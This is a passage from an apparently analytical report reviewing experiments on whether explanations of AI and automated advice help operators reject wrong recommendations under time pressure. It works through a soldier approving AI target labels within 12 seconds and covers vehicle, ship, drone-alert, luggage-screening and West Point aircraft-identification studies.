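Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on 200 missions each, 100 at each level of transparency. The Recommender was right 75 percent of the time. The table gives the results for the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence.

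| | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Average time for a right decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

These averages imply that right decisions rose from about 82 in 100 to between 86 and 87. The students improved because they accepted more good advice without accepting more bad advice. They also found the work easier with high transparency. But they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. On the tablet, a similar result would mean the soldier dismissed fewer hostile vehicles but was as likely as before to accept a hostile label on a family's car.

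The laboratory's other experiments show much the same pattern. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the laboratory's experiments and found that higher transparency led people to accept more correct advice and decide faster, and raised their trust. It did not reliably help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender. Taken alone, the two newest experiments, with 73 and 88 students, showed no significant overall gain in sensitivity.

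### Why wrong advice still gets through

People may check advice less when it comes with an explanation. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants did a similar task and could check the advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. Higher transparency led them to check less often but did not change how accurate their decisions were.

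Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because accuracy did not fall. That seems fair for this task, where the display may have made some use of the calculator unnecessary. In the field, a soldier who checks less is also less likely to find an error that the explanation cannot reveal, such as a delayed video or an outdated database entry.

Raising the penalty for mistakes worked better than explaining the advice. Participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, although they also reported a higher workload. However, Tatasciore and colleagues found that a similar payment scheme did not improve accuracy among their 73 students.

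How often the aid is right also affects how closely people look at its reasons. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a Recommender that was correct on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. The display showed either the final scores with their workings (high transparency) or the scores alone (medium transparency). With the medium display, participants were less likely to follow correct advice if it came from the less reliable aid. With the full workings, this difference disappeared. People could see when the less reliable aid had got a particular mission right.

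Seeing the workings did not protect people against the better aid's mistakes. Participants with high transparency accepted about 35 percent of the better aid's wrong advice and 24 percent of the worse aid's. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because it appeared in one planned comparison but the overall test found no clear effect. The better aid made errors in only about 12 of its 120 missions, so each person had few chances to catch one.

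Still, the result fits the automation conundrum. When an aid is right nine times in ten, most checks find nothing, so people have good reason to check less. In this experiment, a detailed and readable explanation did not solve that problem.

### Labels, warnings and choice

If people don't know when to look closely, the aid could display its confidence level. In the 2024 study, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, which was accurate.

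The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, though the students used them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, the students accepted 26 percent of its wrong advice, compared with 36 percent when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of its correct advice, 87 percent instead of 91 percent. They became more cautious but no better at telling which recommendations were wrong. When the Recommender was highly confident, the students made the right decision about 88 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted all its advice.

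In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, asking them to take their time and check the display. The message did not improve their use of the advice, but higher transparency did.

Some researchers think the recommendation itself is the problem, because it gives people an answer before they have thought about the question. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students, who each did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The students saw either no extra information, the final scores, or the scores with the full workings. The recommendations were right 82.5 percent of the time.

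Students who had both the extra information and a recommendation chose the right vehicle on 91 percent of missions. Students who had only the extra information were right on 86 percent, no better than those who had neither. They were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate when they had to decide for themselves (94 percent correct, compared with 93), but this did not lead to better choices. Recommendations raised accuracy overall, from 85 to 89 percent. The extra information did not help by a statistically significant margin more with a recommendation than without one, so the experiment does not prove that explanations need a recommendation to be useful. However, it gives designers little reason to expect that removing the recommendation will improve decisions.

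Tatasciore and colleagues gave people control over the explanation, expecting that those who asked for it would read it more carefully. The 73 students in the first experiment asked for higher transparency on 39 percent of missions, and the 88 in the second on 43 percent. They did not have to wait for the extra information, and it added little clutter. Even so, 33 of the 161 students never asked for it.

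In the first experiment, students asked for more information on missions they had rated as harder, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Neither experiment found that choosing whether to see more information made participants more accurate. This may be because a mission's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the Recommender has made a mistake. Someone who opens the explanation only on hard missions would not see it when the Recommender is wrong about an easy one.

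### When people cannot easily check the answer

Most people can do the vehicle task well without help, which is unusual. In harder tasks, an operator may be unable to work out the answer alone, and would then have less to compare the aid's reasons with.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked people to find a hostile ship. The analysis included 126 online participants. Each steered a ship on a screen with six others, one of which either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. About a quarter of all the ships' movements were random. Participants could take up to 35 steps before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour, and from the sixth step an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship.

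Half of the participants also saw a sentence explaining the aid's choice, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. They trusted the aid more than the other participants did (5.5 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale), but their accuracy was not significantly different. When the aid was wrong, they followed it 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those without the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

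Participants paused longer when the sentence first appeared, so they had not simply ignored it. Patton and colleagues suggest that tracking six ships left them little attention for using it. They also note that participants who found the right ship nearly always recognized its behaviour anyway, so the sentence may have added little. Another weakness is that the sentence described only the highlighted ship. If another ship had matched the participant's movements on 12 of the 15 moves, the participant would not have known that the choice was close.

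An explanation that is easier to read may also be easier to accept without checking. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts. A second could explore a dashboard showing what had influenced each verdict and what would have changed it. A third could ask a language model questions about the same evidence.

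The researchers recorded what participants thought before and after using their interface. They also chose alerts on which the software was sometimes wrong with high confidence and sometimes right with low confidence, so its confidence didn't reliably indicate whether it was right.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
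| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but accepting every one of the software's verdicts would have given 70 percent accuracy. People using the language model barely beat that figure, and those with no explanation fell well short of it. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from people agreeing more often with software that was better at the task than they were.

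The last row of the table shows that people given explanations were much more likely to give up a correct judgement. This is the most worrying result, because a soldier who has correctly recognized a vehicle as harmless could be persuaded otherwise. People using the language model gave up correct judgements most often, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a fluent answer discourages people from inspecting the evidence. But each group had only 19 people, and each person saw only six wrong verdicts. The reported test compared all three groups at once, so it can't be used to conclude that the language model was worse than the dashboard.

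Comparing these experiments shows how much depends on what people can do unaided.

| Task | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles (2024 study, no confidence labels) | 84% in practice | 75% | 82% with low transparency, 86–87% with high |
| Hostile ships | About 50% | 87% | 75% |
| Drone alerts | Not reported | 70% | 62% without an explanation, 71–74% with one |

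In the vehicle task, people with a good explanation did better than the aid alone and better than they had done unaided during practice, although some of the improvement since practice may have come from experience. In the ship task, people did much better with the aid than without it, but worse than if they had always followed it. They rejected some correct advice because they could not tell when their own judgement was worse than the aid's.

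A soldier who knows the local vehicles well may therefore benefit from an explanation that would not help a newcomer. The same soldier might also reject a wrong label without any explanation, so a fair test of the tablet would have to measure how well soldiers do without it.

### Experienced intelligence analysts

For the first experiment on explanations in *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) recruited 75 professional analysts with experience of satellite imagery, of whom 47 finished. The analysts had worked with images for eight years on average. They were asked to count the four-door sedans in four blurred satellite pictures with the help of a count from AI software.

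Some analysts received only the software's count. Others received a table of statistics for six versions of the model and instructions to choose the version with the lowest scores on two measures of fit. The analysts with the table counted more accurately. This is the best result for explanation among experienced people, but its cause is unclear.

The "explanation" did not describe how the software recognized a sedan. The analysts who saw it did not follow the software's advice more closely, and doing so would not have helped much, because Hood had generated the recommendations at random around the right answer. The analysts may have improved because the table showed that the six versions disagreed. In the sample given to participants, the estimates ranged from 4 to 26 cars, which gave anyone who noticed a good reason to count again. If so, showing a soldier that several models disagree could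 be more useful than showing why one of them chose a label.

In a second experiment, intelligence staff who worked as business analysts and editors counted errors in a text. Those who could choose between the simple and detailed formats were more accurate, whichever format they chose. This conflicts with the results for the Australian students, who gained nothing from having a choice. Differences in the people, the tasks or the kind of choice may explain this. Hood also found that the staff with a choice were more engaged, so they may just have tried harder.

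Another pair of Hood's experiments suggests that presentation alone can change how often people accept advice. Online participants played film executives who received AI recommendations about which films to make. Those the experimenter had made to feel inexpert accepted more recommendations when the format switched between words and percentages after practice, although the switch carried no information about whether a recommendation was good. The task had no objectively right answers, so the experiments could not test whether the switch affected accuracy.

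### Explanations and trust

A study can find that explanations raise trust without testing whether anyone makes better decisions. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians with no medical training chose which of two casualties to treat. They then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made either the same kind of choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The study was part of DARPA's In the Moment programme, which concerns decisions on which experts disagree.

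Some participants saw an explanation of the decision-maker's choice, some could open one with a button, and some had none. Trust depended most on whether the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. When the two agreed, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The odds were 0.64 times as great with no explanation as with one behind a button, but this difference was not statistically significant.

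Smith and colleagues' statistical model does not support their conclusion that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the decision-maker, and so reinforce trust more than they create it. The conclusion is plausible, but the tests of whether the effect of explanations depended on agreement were far from significant. The estimated effect was slightly larger among people who disagreed. Removing the explanation multiplied their odds of higher trust by 0.64, compared with about 0.90 for people who agreed.

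If the claim were true, an explanation would make soldiers using the tablet more confident in judgements they already held, including wrong ones, and would do little to change their minds when the software had detected something they had missed. Testing this would require cases with known answers, which the triage study deliberately excluded.

### When explanations help

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021, about half of them military. When people were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it, greater transparency generally improved their performance and their awareness of the situation without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task, the type of machine and how well designers had fitted the extra information into the main display. Two earlier reviews, of five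 experiments each, had found less consistent benefits.

The later experiments help explain this variation. People gained most when they could check the reasons against other information, for example by comparing the Recommender's graph with the map. A good layout also helped. In the 2025 study by Gegoff and colleagues, students who saw the full workings made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds on average, while those who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds. The fuller display saved students from redoing the sums. The ship and drone-alert studies used written sentences, which take longer to compare with the evidence.

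This favours showing facts on the tablet that a soldier can check at a glance. "Vehicle stopped beside a known launch site" would be more useful than a coloured patch if the map showed the site and when someone had last confirmed it. The soldier could then notice that the site was on another road or had last been confirmed two years ago. Even so, such facts would probably help soldiers more in accepting correct labels than in rejecting wrong ones.

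These findings come mostly from people unlike soldiers. Of the 627 participants in the five Western Australian experiments with reported samples, at least 434 were students, and the rest were students or members of the local community. They typically learned the task in a single session of two to two and a half hours, and many were still improving when it ended. The ship, film and triage studies recruited members of the public online, and the drone-alert study required experience with AI but not with drones.

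The tasks also differed from military work. A student who made a mistake in the vehicle task lost part of a small bonus. Participants had between 24 and 60 seconds for each decision, two to five times as long as the soldier with the tablet had, and usually had nothing else to do. No enemy tried to deceive the Recommender, and the researchers had told participants what kinds of mistake it made.

Some of these differences could make the experiments' results too pessimistic, since trained soldiers with lives at stake may look more carefully than students. Others make the results too optimistic. For example, the students learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, which soldiers often don't find out.

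## What can an operator learn from an explanation in a few seconds?

The soldier with the tablet has 12 seconds to notice the alert, find the vehicle, read the explanation, compare it with the scene, decide and press a button. At four words a second, the soldier could read at most 48 words in that time, and only by doing nothing else. The times below are invented but fairly generous.

| Step | Seconds |
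| --- | --- |
| Notice the alert and find the vehicle in the video | 2 |
| Compare one claim with the scene | 4 |
| Decide | 2 |
| Press "accept" or "reject" | 1 |
| Left for reading | 12 − 9 = 3 |

The soldier can read 12 words in three seconds, such as "Rear resembles a rocket launcher; vehicle stopped twice near the supply depot." But this explanation contains two claims, and the soldier has time to check only one. Checking both would take the total to 16 seconds, and shorter wording could not bring that below 13, even if reading took no time.

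Reading a reason and checking it are therefore separate tasks. If the explanation is faithful, the soldier learns from reading it what the system responded to. To check the reason, the soldier has to compare it with evidence that could show it to be wrong. The video is enough to show that the "launcher" is a ladder, but it doesn't help with the depot. The soldier would need to know who recorded the depot and when, and finding out might take a radio call.

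Automation can also add to the time pressure. Automated systems in air combat keep generating tactical options, so aircrews have to make decisions more often, as Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*.

### How long explanations take

Explanations often slow people down, some forms much more than others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. Compared with no explanation, the second choice took 1.9 times as long when the important features were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written description. At the same ratios, a soldier who needed two seconds to decide about a label with no explanation would take 3.8, 6.4 and 8 seconds with these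 explanations.

The extra time may help if people use it to think, but participants took only about half as long over the second choice when the AI agreed with their first. A soldier who already suspects the vehicle might therefore look only briefly at the reasons for a hostile label, even when both the soldier and the software are wrong.

Ship navigators also took longer to understand a system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 navigators information from an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. More transparent displays gave the navigators better situation awareness without adding to their workload, and helped them understand the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. However, the researchers advise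 care in using such displays for time-critical work. The soldier does not have the few extra seconds that a navigator usually has when another ship is several miles away.

Some transparent displays save time. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, describes experiments in which transparency helped people start evasive manoeuvres for drones sooner and judge plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission faster. Such time savings are plausible when the display does work people would otherwise do themselves, such as adding up scores. But faster decisions can mean less checking. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, the transparent display that reduced checking also eliminated the extra time people otherwise spent on high-risk decisions.

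### Twelve seconds instead of 25

The most direct test used the Western Australian vehicle task with the same time limit as the soldier's. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Participants were more accurate overall when transparency was higher, and they trusted the system more and found it more usable, but the higher transparency did not remove the harm done by time pressure.

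Invented figures for right decisions out of 100 show what such a pattern could look like.

| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low transparency | 84 | 78 |
| High transparency | 88 | 82 |

In this example, time pressure reduces the number of right decisions by six with either display, and transparency adds four at either speed. A soldier with 12 seconds still does better with the explanation, so the experiment does not imply that explanations are useless under pressure. It also does not prove that they help equally at both speeds, because an experiment can fail to detect a real difference. The result does give reason to doubt that a good explanation can make up for lost time. With these figures, a soldier who gains the explanation but loses 13 seconds makes 82 right decisions instead of 84.

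Time pressure and transparency may also affect different kinds of error. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, summarize the experiment as showing that people detected fewer of the aid's mistakes when they had less time. In the laboratory's pooled results, transparency mainly helped people accept correct advice. If the same is true at 12 seconds, an explanation would help the soldier act on more of the correct hostile labels, but it would not make up for the wrong labels the soldier fails to catch for lack of time.

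Correct decisions in the laboratory's 2024 study took almost 11 seconds on average, even with the vehicle task's convenient display. A 12-second limit therefore leaves just enough time for an average decision, and probably too little for many of the harder ones.

### Looking less and agreeing more

When people have to search faster, they usually search less accurately. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reports this trade-off across studies of tasks ranging from X-ray screening to searching for letters and shapes.

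An aid can hide how much less people search under time pressure. In two experiments with simulated medical images, people searched for target letters either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people working alone less accurate, but not those with the aid. People searched less under time pressure and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. At both levels of time pressure, people with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

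Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how much of each X-ray image people examined. Their 45 participants looked for guns and knives by moving a window that uncovered about 6 percent of the image at a time. When a bag contained no weapon, participants who had 5 seconds to search uncovered less of the image than those who had 10.

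This makes sense, because a person can stop searching a bag after finding a gun but has to search the whole bag to be sure there isn't one. Similarly, the soldier may need only one clearly visible launch tube to confirm a hostile label, but has to look over the whole vehicle to rule out a weapon. Time pressure is therefore likely to do the most harm to the check that would protect a harmless vehicle.

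People also rely more on an aid when they have seen less for themselves. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether both pictures showed the same person, then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy most after shorter viewing times, but they remained less accurate than the system alone.

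When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every viewing time. The faces had disappeared by the time the advice appeared, so nobody could look again. The system was wrong about only 6 of the 78 pairs, which gave each person few chances to correct it.

None of these experiments included explanations of individual results, but they are still relevant to whether explanations can help. A soldier can use an explanation to catch a wrong label only by comparing the explanation with the evidence. People under time pressure examine less of the evidence, and an explanation gives them one more thing to look at.

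The experiments also cast doubt on human review that is mostly a formality. Suppose an aid labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly. A hurried reviewer catches one of its five mistakes but overrules four correct labels, so together they get 92 right. On the road where only 32 of 100 alerts are correct, a reviewer who overruled the same shares of right and wrong labels would raise the number of correct decisions from 32 to about 44, but rejecting every alert would raise it to 68.

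Requiring a person to press "accept" therefore does not ensure that the person improves accuracy. Human review also lets a soldier consider whether an attack is lawful or wise. But this too takes time, and haste may weaken the soldier's sense of responsibility. Salatino and colleagues gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 73.3 with the longer limit and 70.8 with the shorter one, a small but statistically significant drop.

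A person with an aid sometimes does at least as well as the aid alone. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's advice when they had enough time. Under time pressure they followed it more, and did as well as the aid or better. The paper's newer experiment suggests that this benefit appears only when targets are hard to find. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone task also depended more on their aid when rushed. These results support following a very good aid, but they do not show that people under pressure can tell when it is wrong.

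### Speed at the price of more bad advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested an easy-to-check explanation under time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their second experiment, 316 people followed written rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. For some participants, an AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it. It recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a poorer or wrong one. Some participants saw timers, including one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per alien.

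| | Accuracy without / with timers | Seconds per alien without / with timers | Poor or wrong advice followed without / with timers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

The accuracy figures give half credit for a medicine that works but is not the best. Participants who saw the AI's advice first worked almost twice as fast with timers and lost only three points of accuracy, while people without AI lost 15. But they also followed 59 percent of the poor or wrong advice with timers, compared with 41 percent without. The small loss in average accuracy is a good result if the goal is to treat as many aliens as possible, but it would be misleading if following wrong advice could mean attacking a family's car.

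The explanation did not prevent this increase, but its effect is unknown because nobody in the experiment received a recommendation without an explanation. The timers were also much less demanding than a 12-second limit.

In the researchers' first experiment, 159 people worked in alternating periods with and without timers. When the advice came first, the timers did not significantly increase how often people followed poor or wrong advice. One reason may be that people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. If soldiers do the same, a unit that always trains for speed may check the tablet less carefully even when it has plenty of time.

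### Shorter, adaptive and earlier explanations

Attempts to help people use AI advice well have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people relied on AI. It reported positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty studies used novices, so their results may not apply to trained soldiers.

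A summary that takes two or three seconds to read would have room for 8 to 12 words. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of this general kind, though not in an engagement like the soldier's. Participants used very small devices to act on a language model's recommendations. Every form of explanation slowed them down, but short structured explanations added less than half as much time as ordinary text. Participants also reported understanding the reasons better than they did with no explanation. The researchers measured speed, acceptance and users' opinions, which do not show whether the shorter format helped people reject bad recommendations.

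*The effects of dashboard design form on driving information reading performance* found that people made more errors reading driving information when they had two seconds than when they had four. They also made fewer errors with a progress bar than with a pointer alone. A designer should therefore test whether soldiers can read a summary correctly in the time they will have, not just count its words.

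Any short summary leaves something out. Removing the depot from the earlier example would save reading time, but the operator would no longer see that the label depends on a database that might be out of date.

Letting people open only the information they want can also save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment with uncrewed vehicles in which people who could request information decided faster than those who had to step through all of it, and were similarly accurate. The people who had the choice requested the extra information on 68 percent of trials.

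Explanations that adapt to a person's workload are mostly still proposals. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) describes an untested conceptual framework for a system that would estimate workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements. The system would then give overloaded users short summaries and offer more detail when they could absorb it.

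The framework also risks encouraging unwarranted trust. When the AI performs badly, one suggested response is a reassuring explanation to recover the user's trust. But a soldier whose tablet has started labelling tractors as rocket launchers should trust it less. Corrective explanations, which the framework allows for, would be more useful here if the system could detect its own mistakes.

*Less or More* tested an adaptive explanation with users. They took less time with it than with ordinary text but, by the study's estimates, more time than with a structured explanation that was always visible, so adaptation does not guarantee a faster decision.

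Swaroop and colleagues explored a different kind of adaptation, based on the person and the difficulty of the puzzle. People who tended to follow poor advice scored 70 percent on hard puzzles if they had to answer before seeing the advice, compared with 55 percent if they saw it first. For other people, answering first mostly just took longer. These results come from an exploratory analysis of data the researchers had already collected, so the approach still needs testing in a system that adapts while people work.

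Several experiments have tested a forced check, in which everyone must answer before seeing the advice. In the alien task with timers, this reduced the share of poor or wrong advice that people followed from 59 to 44 percent. But it added 14 seconds per alien, which is longer than the soldier has for the whole decision.

People can make a simpler judgement in less time. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage, with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure harmed performance both with and without it. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure harmed only the performance of people working without the aid. People with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

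For a forced check, the tablet could show the vehicle without a label for three seconds and ask the soldier to tap "weapon visible" or "no weapon visible". If the label then conflicted with the answer, the system could hold the alert for a second look. This would stop the label from influencing the soldier's first impression, but it would help only if a person could recognize the weapon in the video. The soldier might still abandon a correct answer, as many people did in the experiment on drone cyberattack alerts.

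Studying explanations before the mission avoids the time limit. Guided sessions taught the StarCraft players when an AI partner fails, and the vehicle task suggests that practice also matters. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the high-transparency display gave people no advantage in their first 50 missions. In the last 50, people using it decided faster and were better at telling right advice from wrong than people using the low-transparency display.

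Neither experiment tested whether studying explanations in advance helps soldiers make better decisions in 12 seconds. The approach is still promising, because a soldier who has already learned that the model mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes does not have to read about it during the alert. In the time budget above, this would leave seven seconds instead of four for looking at the vehicle. The soldier would need new training whenever developers changed the model or the enemy changed its camouflage.

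Within a few seconds, a soldier may be able to:

- spot an obvious mismatch, such as a highlighted patch that falls on the road or a "launch tube" that is plainly a ladder;
- recognize a type of mistake that the soldier has already studied.

The same few seconds are not enough to:

- check whether the video is delayed or a database entry is out of date;
- find out how often the system is right on this kind of road;
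- establish whether the stated reason is what actually produced the label.

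## How do soldiers and cadets respond to AI advice in experiments?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public. Researchers have also tested Israeli military personnel, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and air battle managers from the United States and its allies. These participants are much closer to the soldier with the tablet, although none faced an enemy during the tests.

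### Approving a strike

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, run with Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. In their University of Haifa project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they left open whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they doubt the AI and do not know who would answer for its mistakes.

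Participants read about a possible strike and decided whether to approve it. The information came from either human intelligence officers or the AI system, and the scenarios differed in how much the strike would harm civilians. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human officers, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives approval rates or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the preference would matter in practice.

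More detailed information eliminated the difference between the human and AI sources. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the study's abstract, describes the extra detail as three points of source data, shown only in the second experiment. If so, other differences between the experiments, such as who took part or what was happening in the war at the time, could also have affected the result.

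Participants could have become warier of the AI when more civilians were at risk without any special dislike of machines or any change in their opinion of the AI. Suppose they believed that human officers were right 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. If they thought a wrongful strike was three times as bad as a missed target, they should have approved any strike with a chance of being right above 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and advice from both sources would have met that threshold. With more civilians nearby, they might have thought a wrongful strike was six times as bad. The threshold would then have been 6 / (6 + 1) = 0.86, and only the human officers' advice would have met it.

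Whether the participants' caution was a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is less reliable than human officers, approving fewer of its strikes is good judgement. The researchers call the preference "algorithm aversion", but that term fits only if participants were too wary.

The comparison is also a weak test for automation bias, because the approval rates would have matched if participants had approved mistaken recommendations from both sources equally often. To detect automation bias, researchers need to include some recommendations they know are wrong and show participants enough evidence for a careful person to see the error.

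The finding about explanations has the same gap. The reported outcome is how often people approved strikes, which does not show how often they were right. The figures below are invented and cover 100 AI recommendations, of which 70 are sound and 30 are mistaken. Suppose participants approve 66 of every 100 recommendations from human officers.

| AI recommendations | Sound ones approved (of 70) | Mistaken ones approved (of 30) | Total approved | Right decisions (of 100) |
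| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without source data | 42 | 12 | 54 | 42 + 18 = 60 |
| With source data, if it makes people more discerning | 60 | 6 | 66 | 60 + 24 = 84 |
| With source data, if it only makes people more favourable | 48 | 18 | 66 | 48 + 12 = 60 |

In the last two rows, the source data closes the gap between the AI and the human officers. People make far better decisions in one row, but in the other they are no more accurate than before and approve six more mistaken strikes. According to the study's abstract, the explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice, but people can think carefully and still be wrong. In the experiment on drone cyberattack alerts, many people who explored an explanation gave up a correct judgement.

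An officer can check source data against other knowledge, which gives some reason to hope for the better outcome. But a person or program has to choose which facts to show, and could show three that favour a strike while omitting a fourth, such as that a family has since moved into the building.

According to the comment on Schneier's post, approval also depended on the person, with men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approving more strikes. If so, two officers looking at the same screen may apply very different standards, and a better explanation of the AI's output would not remove that difference.

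Reluctant officers can still approve many more strikes if the software proposes enough of them. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80 percent of the targets from the traditional process and only 40 percent of those from the AI, they would approve 80 strikes and 7,300 strikes respectively.

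### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used a task with right and wrong answers. In May 2025, they showed 236 West Point cadets pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to the cadets' own side or the enemy. The cadets had learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds.

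The cadets gave an answer, then received advice and could change their answer, except in about one round in nine, when they received no advice and their first answer stood. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as having had "extensive testing and training" in these conditions or as still undergoing that testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

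The civilian figures come from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task in 2022. For a fair comparison, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

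| | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, as a share of those rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

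The third and fifth rows both show how often people followed wrong advice, one as a share of all rounds and the other as a share of the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the share of all rounds is about half as large. On both measures, cadets made this error less than half as often as civilians.

Kahn and colleagues label the fourth row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that the two groups were equally prone to it. This is probably misleading, because they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The row therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change. If it excluded them, about nine in ten people in each group would have had to reject correct advice.

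If the AI was right in half of the rounds and people's first answers were correct as often as in practice, then by a rough calculation the cadets would have received correct advice in 258 rounds and begun about 59 of those with a wrong answer. They changed their answer in 29 (258 − 229), so they kept a wrong answer in about 30, or half of the 59. By the same calculation, civilians kept a wrong answer in about 304 of 382 such rounds, or 80 percent.

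On these assumptions, the cadets were much better than the civilians at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But the timed rounds were harder than practice. If only 60 percent of the cadets' first answers were right, they would have kept about 72 percent of their wrong answers. The two groups would then be fairly close, so the published figures don't show whether cadets were less averse to AI advice.

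### Why were the cadets harder to mislead?

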